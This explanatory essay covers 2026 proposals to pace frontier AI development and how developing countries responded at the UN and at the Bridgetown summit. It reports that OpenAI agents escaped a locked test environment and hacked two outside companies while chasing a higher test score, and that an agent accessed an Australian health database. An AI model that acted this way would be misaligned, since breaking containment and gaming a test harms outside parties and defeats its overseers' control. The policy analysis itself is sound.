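The UN's texts on AI set no limit on how fast companies may develop it. In the second half of 2026, employees and leaders of these companies began asking for a way to set one. They used the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Developing countries had no common reply. Some signed a call for stricter control, some wanted a say in any decision, and a few objected to the fear of AI or to regulation itself.

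### The employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They said this was needed because every company and country is under "intense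 competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

The signatories wanted a way to slow frontier AI to be in place before it was needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The request did not specify which countries would join, and it offered those without a frontier laboratory nothing specific beyond a lower risk.

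AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described some possible tools soon afterwards. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Under another, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training about nine months earlier. The most ambitious is a legal limit on each company's risk, which outside assessors would estimate.

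The 70% rule could help countries without AI laboratories because it would shift chips from research to customers. A company that raised its customers' share of compute from 40% to 70% could serve up to 75% more requests. Users in Nairobi would wait longer for better models but might pay less for existing ones.

### Amodei's two plans

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

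Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

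On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The technology writer Michael Parekh summarises it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government agencies or licensed testers could block training runs as well as releases. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An agency would also hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. In a second article, Parekh describes the result as close to a "license to train".

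Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

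Neither Amodei's three steps nor the principles for a law include compute, money or guaranteed access for other countries. Amodei intends the principles for laws outside the United States too, but Ghana's parliament, for example, has no frontier training runs to license and could at most decide which finished models may enter the country's market.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. The text lists 22 leaders (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, although Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counts 21 countries. The countries include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

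The leaders ask for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation of frontier models. They address this demand to companies, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

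The call includes access among its requests, unlike the letter and Amodei's plans. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and ask governments to ensure that every region has scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They don't specify an amount of funding or promise any chips, but a Kenyan official could still cite the call when asking a signatory to pay for a testing laboratory.

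| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide | What it offers countries without frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | The US government and unnamed partners | Lower risk |
| Amodei, September and November | Training, release and research use of the most capable models | Companies at first, then government agencies | Lower risk and principles for their own laws |
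| Finland and Norway, September | Release of untested frontier models | Companies and governments, perhaps an international institution | Help with science and evaluation, and a possible seat in the institution |

### What governments said at the UN

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main passages from governments outside the leading AI powers.

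Several speakers were mainly concerned with who writes the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to receiving standards that these countries had not adequately helped to create. This argument is compatible with strict limits on AI. South Africa's president signed the Nordic call three days before his foreign minister demanded an African stake in the rules.

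Others accepted limits provided that access continued. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control the technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also welcomed the UN's dialogue and backed a Chinese-led initiative on cooperation. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he warned against AI becoming part of the arms race.

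Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also stressed access. She said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", supported the UN's proposed capacity-building fund, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it something to bargain with, although the metal goes mainly into batteries and very little goes into chips.

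India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. This position is compatible with safety rules, even strict ones, that a country chooses for itself. It would conflict with an international institution's claim to the power to stop an Indian training run.

Nigeria and Argentina both opposed starting from AI's dangers, for different reasons. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia" and spoke of what AI could do for health, schools and farming. He also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to governments having the power to limit what others create, and promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria might accept a rule that every country had helped to write, with generous aid attached, but Milei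 would presumably still oppose the limit itself.

The two leading AI powers also disagreed about the UN's role. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had dismissed the concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax". But the White House had also agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

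On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. An accident at a frontier laboratory can harm countries that have no such laboratory. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, said that only a few companies and their home governments can slow the technology down (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

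### When a slowdown becomes gatekeeping

Dar's warning could refer to rivals who want to reach the frontier or to people who only want to use good models, and a slowdown affects the two groups differently.

The effect of a slowdown law on rivals depends on how much of their progress comes from the leaders. Suppose the leaders are three months ahead, about the present lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight one, and a law halves their speed. If progress is measured in months at today's speed and rivals advance at speed b, the gap after t months is 3 + (0.5 − b)t. Rivals who work independently keep their full speed, so b is 1. If half their progress comes from copying the leaders' published methods or training on their models' answers, that half slows down too, and b falls to 0.75.

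| Followers' situation | Speed (b) | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fully independent | 1 | None; closed after 6 months |
| Half of progress comes from the leaders | 0.75 | None; closed after 12 months |
| Same as above, but the leaders stop sharing anything | 0.5 | 3 months |
| Leaders stop sharing, and the law slows the followers too | 0.25 | 6 months |

In this example, a slowdown alone lets the followers catch up. Secrecy can cancel that effect, and secrecy combined with a limit on everyone widens the gap. No one knows what share of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' work. It may be large, because Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with far less compute, though they also concentrate their chips on a few projects.

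Some advocates of pacing count on this dependence. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. mtslive, in *America First*, notes that global coordination is considered necessary because China might otherwise overtake the United States. If American pacing slows both countries, the United States can act without waiting for China. But a slowdown in China would also delay the Chinese open-weight models that many developing countries use.

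Amodei wrote in September that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep export controls on chips. Anthropic has also urged democracies, in a paper on the years to 2028, not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Limiting China's access to advanced AI is therefore an open aim. Amodei's reason is the serious danger of authoritarian governments leading in AI. Pakistan is not the target, but the restrictions would still affect it if its developers rely on Chinese models.

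People who only want to use AI lose little at first when developers train new models more slowly, because existing models stay on sale and most clinics, schools and tax offices have barely begun to use them. Users lose more when a company withholds a finished model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It can use such a model in its own research after 14 days, while outsiders may wait much longer. The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule would tend to reverse this order, since the public would usually get a model before its maker could use it to build the next one.

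Licensing could also lock in the leaders' advantage. A limit set just above the best existing models would let their owners keep them and require everyone else to stop at the same level. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar for the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons. Compliance costs weigh more on newcomers, too. If testing and evaluators cost $100 million, that would add less than 4% to the cost of a $2.8 billion training run, but it is nearly four times what six months of chips cost Sarvam in India.

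The exemption for companies away from the frontier covers Sarvam. Even if the company had used its whole allotment to train one model, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed, the training would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of Grok 4's. But the threshold for the exemption has to rise with the frontier, because ordinary national models would reach any fixed level of ability within a few years and need licences as well. A fixed level might be justified for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, but much less so for a score of general ability.

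### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say the companies asking for regulation would benefit from it. The usual term is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

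The timing is suspicious but proves little, since a leader with real worries would propose the same thing. The content of the rules is better evidence. A Lawfare article reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter requirements for small companies that are not at the frontier. His November plan would also let government agencies block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking easy rules would be unlikely to propose. Moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security is also a sacrifice for the company.

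These replies work well for a start-up in Lagos, but less well for a serious challenger, such as several middle-sized countries building a frontier model together. Such a group would have to satisfy the regulators as soon as it began to compete. If it trained the model in the United States, it would need a licence from the US government, whose companies it was challenging.

How much discretion the regulator has therefore matters. The AI Futures Project observes that fixed shares of compute apply equally to every frontier company, while a hostile government could more easily abuse risk assessments. Amodei prefers judgements about capability and safety, and asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. The June order against Anthropic's models gives foreign governments reason to ask for more, including published criteria and a right to appeal.

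### The Paris Call and access to markets

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris on 9 November promised to look for dangerous abilities in the most powerful models and to warn one another when something serious went wrong. French president Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market.

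Such a condition would give a voluntary pledge some force, as trade rules did for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The European Union has a large enough market to impose it, but a poor country acting alone does not. The condition could also harm exporters in developing countries if it covered every AI product, since a small software company in Dakar might have to prove to European buyers that it met standards written in Paris. Limiting the condition to makers of frontier models would avoid most of this harm. The condition would not, however, stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model whose maker had refused to sign.

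### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and planned no negotiated outcome. Military AI was again off the agenda.

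Secretary-General Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply these measures. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

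Such a framework would meet the concerns of Barbados and India better than those of Pakistan. Every country could help write it and none would have to adopt it, but it could not stop a leading state from restricting exports or compel a frontier company to slow down. Its main practical value would be its support for weaker countries. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have only six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no such team to respond if an AI agent breaks into a ministry's computers.

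Mottley was more concrete, agreeing that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados and that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. The buyer's ability to say "no more", she argued, "has to be a condition of the sale". In June, foreign governments had complained that Washington could switch off models they wanted to keep, whereas Mottley wanted the power to get rid of a model that had become dangerous.

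Shutting off a hosted model is fairly simple. A ministry can cancel its account, withdraw the passwords that let the model into its systems, and have network operators block the provider. But officials will hesitate to do this unless the ministry has another way to do the work. These steps also will not stop an agent attacking the bank from a data centre abroad, unless the contract obliges the company to stop that agent on request. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little power to insist on such a clause, though Caribbean governments would have more if they bought together. The contract or the law should also define an emergency, because a government could otherwise cut off its citizens' chatbots before an election.

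Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists create regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua does not report a funding amount, host country or number of chips. Gitau estimated Africa's needs at only 285 chips, so a useful start need not be expensive, although staff, electricity and storage would add to the cost.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. The two positions are compatible because a company can train new models more slowly while more people start using existing ones. Microsoft would profit from wider use, but the distinction answers part of the Nigerian objection, since slower progress at the frontier need not delay a farming service in Kano that runs on last year's model.

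The summit issued the non-binding "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Nordic call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need*.

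So far the Nordic call has had the clearest follow-up. Thirty-two states had signed it by 20 November, up from 20 at the launch. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Governments can take up Guterres's framework at the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at a Swiss summit in Geneva in June. Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies that year, wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI. The regional chip pools still have no host, budget or contributors.
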